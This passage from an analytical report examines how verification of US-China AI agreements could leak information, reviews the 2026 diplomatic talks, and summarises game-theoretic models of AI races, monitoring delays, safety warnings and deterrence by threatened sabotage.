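This device exists only as a specification so far. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Other parts of the system would take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and external monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Inspections and interviews are available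 now, but they are among the hardest methods to keep from revealing too much.

### What a yes or no can leak

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, but a rival can learn a lot from several of them. Suppose a state has carried out a training run of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and an inspector may ask whether it exceeded any limit the inspector chooses. By halving the range on a logarithmic scale each time, the inspector could narrow it from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about 1.5 with only four answers. Negotiators can prevent this by specifying the question in the treaty.

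Even the answer to a fixed question gives a rival some information. If a state passes a monthly check that it has kept to a training limit, this confirms that it has made no run above the limit, which helps its rival judge the strongest model it could have. If a test finds no dangerous hacking skills in a model, the rival learns that the model is probably not much use as a cyberweapon.

Daley warns that a series of such answers could also show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially if the rival combines them with data on power use, hiring and supplies. The rival can also store the answers and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley therefore proposes "filterability", a requirement that the monitored state be able to verify what others collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks,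 but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

Better analysis could make an agreement harder to reach. If a state fears what its rival's AI will infer, it will hand over less data. The rival will then be less certain of compliance and ask for more access, which will make the first state more afraid. No measurement can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, Moscow offered three nuclear test inspections a year while Washington wanted seven, and Daley regards both numbers as political judgments.

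A refusal to answer is also informative, though less than it seems. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could count refusal as a violation. Inferring more than that is risky, as Iraq showed when it resisted inspectors despite having no active weapons program to hide.

### How much would a rival really learn?

The argument that verification would add little rests on how much rivals already know. Public sources show that the United States has several times as much compute as China and that its released models are several months ahead. Governments also have intelligence from their own satellites and spies. A rival that knows all this would gain little from an exact chip count, and the state whose chips are counted would give away little by allowing it.

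Verification might add a lot because chip counts leave so much out. Outsiders don't know what most of China's chips are running, how strong OpenAI's internal models are or which training methods gave Anthropic its recent speedup. A log of chip use or a test of internal models could reveal such information, some of which would help a rival catch up.

Each argument is right about some checks, and how much a check would reveal also depends on the country. Outsiders can already study American hardware more easily than Chinese hardware, and Chinese models more easily than American ones. American officials would therefore probably learn more from chip counts, and Chinese officials more from model tests and training logs. A treaty that applied identical checks to both sides would reveal more about one than the other. Washington might accept chip counts but refuse tests of its internal models, while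 Beijing might prefer the reverse.

This comparison starts from public knowledge. If Chinese spies already know how strong the best American models are, testing those models would disclose less than the comparison suggests, but American negotiators can't be sure what the spies know.

### Common knowledge

Verification can make a fact common knowledge even when both sides already know it, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Secret satellite images can't do this, because neither government can be sure what the other has seen.

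Suppose Washington and Beijing are both observing a limit on training. Each correctly believes the other is complying, but neither is sure that its own compliance has been noticed. Washington may worry that Beijing hasn't noticed American compliance and might break the limit out of fear. Washington might then break it first to protect itself.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice of whether to develop superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 points, that chance would have to be more than one in two. In either case, each side's decision depends on what it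 expects the other to do, which in turn depends on what the other believes.

A report signed by inspectors from both countries gives the two governments a shared set of facts. Coe and Vaynman's model similarly assumes that both states see a public signal of cheating. Open-source estimates partly provide such shared facts, since officials in both capitals can read Epoch AI's figure for Horinger and assume that the other side has read it. But either government can dismiss that figure as an outsider's guess more easily than it can dismiss its own declaration.

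One drawback of common knowledge is that it can make a gap harder for a government to ignore. A government that privately knows it is behind can choose to do nothing, but its opponents at home may demand a response once it has declared the gap in public.

### What the talks of late 2026 include

No agreement between the United States and China yet requires checks of this kind. Officials from the two countries met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) nonetheless reported in September 2026 that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise would be very hard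 to verify without access to some of either country's most secret systems.

At their Washington summit on September 25, 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but the passages on AI mention no inspections or declarations. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

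The US and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while the Chinese announcement refers to "AI". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but inspectors would need a precise definition of what they were checking.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Those controls are unilateral and give China no right to check anything in return.

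The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, comes closer to verification. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that its signers promise outside testing of models "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak.

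Outside testing could still reveal something new if it covered internal models. French President Emmanuel Macron said participants in earlier talks in Paris had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. But the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to decide which models outsiders see, and without China, neither rival can use the Call to check whether the other is keeping a commitment.

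Joint research on verification may be an easier next step than a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they warn that any joint project could expose sensitive information or let one side plant hidden flaws. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, and an international group of scientists spent two decades developing the methods later used to monitor nuclear tests. Daley thinks a similar effort for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles, and could begin with separate national exercises that test what each method detects and what information it leaks.

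## Would better knowledge of a rival make an AI race safer?

Knowing more about a rival could calm a race by showing a worried government that the other side is far behind or has stopped. It could also show that the two sides are level, which gives both a reason to skip safety work. Several formal models compare the strength of these effects, and their results differ largely because the rivals in each model learn different things about each other.

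### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In this scenario, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

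In the model, the team with the best performance always wins, so a team that knows a rival is just behind will cut corners on safety to keep even a tiny lead. Real research also involves luck, and a slightly weaker team often finishes first.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to allow for luck. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x*, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, *k*:

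k = x − s

State 1's probability of winning the race is:

P₁ = e^(m k₁) ÷ (e^(m k₁) + e^(m k₂))

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *η* is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. When *η* is 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

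The parameter *m* is decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20. (The unit is the performance a state gives up by going from no safety to complete safety, so 0.2 is a fifth of that.)

Decisiveness matters most when two equally capable states know they are level. Suppose one of them raises its safety by a small amount *δ*. It wins half the time, so it gains *δ*/2 from the lower risk of disaster. But its chance of winning falls by *mδ*/4, and each win that goes to the rival instead costs it *ηs*. The gain and the loss balance when:

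s = 2 ÷ (η × m), or 1 if that is lower

With an enmity of 0.9, this gives:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Safety chosen by level states | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 88% | 22% | 78% |
| 20 | 98% | 11% | 89% |

### Public and private knowledge

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations, in which states know both capabilities (public information), only their own (private information), or neither. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own, because a state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has little reason to gamble. Whether public or private information is safer depends on decisiveness, *m*. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. When *m* is about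 6, a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

Two opposing effects produce this result. If states learn that they are far apart, the leader can afford to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners. The effects are easiest to see when decisiveness is extremely high and the better performer always wins. With public information, the leader then chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by *η*. With private information, each state chooses its own capability divided by 1 + *η*. In both cases the level can't exceed 1. Here are two pairs of states with an enmity of 0.9:

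| Capabilities | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 and 2.5 | 0% | 89% |
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 37% | 0% |

In the first row, both strong states would have been careful if neither had known how close the other was. In the second row, the leader would have taken a needless risk out of fear if it had not known that its rival was far behind.

Averaged over all pairs with capabilities between 0 and 3, the formulas give a 27% risk of disaster with public information and 13% with private. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risks are about 63% and 65%. So even when decisiveness is extreme, whether public information is more dangerous also depends on how much the states' capabilities could differ.

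As decisiveness falls, cutting corners on safety does less to help a state win, so states that know they are evenly matched quickly raise their safety levels. States with only private information adjust more slowly because they were never sure that a small change in performance would decide the race. Public information therefore becomes safer than private information.

### Evidence from past races

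Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a historical example for each combination of information and gap. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States sped up its delayed program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and did not set off a race. During the missile gap, American officials wrongly thought they were behind and began a large buildup. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

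These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because each combination has only one case and other explanations are possible. For example, South Africa was not competing with a close rival, and the danger in the missile race was mainly war, not an accident during development.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that good news about a rival may not make a race much safer. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the race, according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. By then the project had other reasons to continue.

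*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, links players' unsafe choices to their position in the race and their opponent's actions. These findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game in which players risked only their own payoffs, but they raise doubts about whether telling a state that it is behind will make it more careful.

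In the model, a state that is far behind also neglects safety. With extreme decisiveness and an enmity of 0.9, its safety level never exceeds 10%. This does no harm in the model because the state loses, and only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since a trailing developer can also lose control of a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter as well, the risk of disaster rose under all three kinds of information.

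### How well the model fits the United States and China

The United States and China each have noisy public estimates of the other, as well as their own secret intelligence. Neither of the two situations that the model compares matches this. Verification would sharpen the estimates they already have, so its effect should be smaller than the difference between private and public information in the model.

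Suppose American officials think China's best models are seven months behind, with a 90% interval of three to eleven months. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 5% chance of near-parity, meaning a true lag of under three months. An exact measurement would have a 95% chance of ruling out near-parity and a 5% chance of confirming it, which might set off a sprint. But officials who can't rule out near-parity may already be racing as if it were true, in which case the measurement would be more likely to calm them.

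The effect also depends on what inspectors measure. Testing internal models could show that the two countries are level, but counting chips almost certainly couldn't.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving something that already exists. By that reasoning it has probably risen, since today's developers mostly improve a known kind of system and can forecast some of the gains. A lead might also grow by itself if AI does more of the research. But Grok 4's narrow lead over the best Chinese model in July 2025 suggests that a large compute advantage may bring only a small performance advantage, though it doesn't show how much a small performance advantage is worth.

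The model also assumes a single finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AI that matches the best humans at everything could dominate the others. If it couldn't, losing would be less terrible, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model. They also point out that the case for racing assumes the rival is racing or soon will be. Evidence against this would weaken the case, however close the two countries were in capability.

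The severity of the disaster also matters. In the model, disaster is never worse than seeing a bitter enemy win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let it be much worse, and each state chooses between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of disaster. If the disaster would be bad enough, both states prefer to pause. If it would be less severe, the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level, as in the earlier models.

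Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Inspectors couldn't remove that uncertainty by counting a rival's chips, but they might reduce it if they discovered that a rival's new method worked.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

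In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its safety level only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. Agreements depend on such responses, and in models that allow them, information about a rival's conduct usually helps.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Advancing it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, racing forever is not an equilibrium once the risk is high enough. Racing forever can be an equilibrium if the delay in finding out is long enough, because a firm that stops first will lose ground for a long time before its rival follows.

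In one of their examples, a race would last one unit of time on average before disaster struck. Endless racing can persist only if a firm takes more than 15 units on average to notice that its rival has stopped. So even very slow monitoring is enough to prevent endless racing in this case, provided each firm believes the other is rational.

Without that trust, faster monitoring can backfire. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the average monitoring delay is more than about 2.3 units, both firms stopping at once is one possible equilibrium. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, it is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6 units, the rival would respond so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile. Improving monitoring from slow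 to moderately fast would remove the only safe outcome. This happens only within a certain range of trust, and nobody knows whether Washington and Beijing are in it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a slowdown rather than a permanent stop. The paper came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In the model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either can happen at levels in between.

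Hidden internal models make such restraint harder to sustain. If a firm secretly races at full speed while its rival keeps to half speed, and the rival finds out only after six months, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. A longer delay makes the lead bigger and cheating more tempting. Tests of internal models could shorten that delay, but they might also reveal the near-parity that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about.

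Both papers are about profit-maximizing firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. A government might care more about relative power than a firm does, and would probably find it harder to tell whether a rival had stopped.

### Safety warnings that reveal progress

States can also learn about each other from what a developer chooses to announce. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, examines a laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model. A public warning lets others prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. It also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, since more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities. (Ding places this among other work on what rivals can observe, including *The simple game theory of AI race*, a 2026 paper by Biais, Landier and Vives.)

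In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Outsiders can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A clearer case of one company reacting to another's progress came in September, when OpenAI reported that it had begun work on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

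In Ding's model, advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent about dangerous findings more often. In a numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28% of other laboratories. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the benefit to defenders slightly outweighs the added risk, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points. With a bigger reward for reporting, laboratories publish more warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

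Ding's remedy is a confidential channel to defenders, which laboratories can use alongside public warnings. In the example, the rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls more than six times as much. This result depends on the rival not seeing the confidential reports. Through the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, however, each side would report directly to its rival. The two governments could limit what they give away by reporting a danger and how to fix it without saying which model revealed the danger.

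Ding also shows that if a laboratory gets no outside reward and warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the overall risk, because it would keep quiet if they didn't. This doesn't hold if the warning also brings publicity or if others would suffer most of the harm from a faster race.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose preventing a dangerous race through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missiles. This threat is meant to deter any state from trying. It works only if rivals can see each other's projects well enough to notice such a bid in time and tell it apart from ordinary AI development.

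AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could reliably observe a rival's progress. Chips and data centers are visible, but a breakthrough may come from a new method. DeepSeek's success partly did, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also be too fast, or spread over too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Spying good enough to reveal a rival's progress would also help a state steal the rival's methods, which could speed up the race.

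Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. A state that missed a real bid would fail to stop it, and one that mistook a large cloud computing project for a bid might start a war. Such false alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real bids but also raise the alarm in 5% of cases without one. After an alarm, the probability of a real bid is:

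(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Almost three-quarters of alarms would be false. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, the share of alarms that were real would rise to 79%. Verification could therefore make this kind of deterrence much less dangerous, if a state threatened with sabotage were willing to let inspectors in.

MIRI, a research institute that favors strict limits on AI, raises similar doubts in *Refining MAIM*. It argues that the red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them, and it questions whether sabotage would stop a determined rival. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

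Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They called for ways to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones, so that states would not attack data centers that only serve consumers, and suggested that AI could eventually help with verification. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as policy, and stabilizing measures could make that temptation less dangerous.

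This is a good argument for giving governments better information, since a frightened government with poor intelligence might attack anyway. But it doesn't show that the information could ever be good enough, especially about new training methods.
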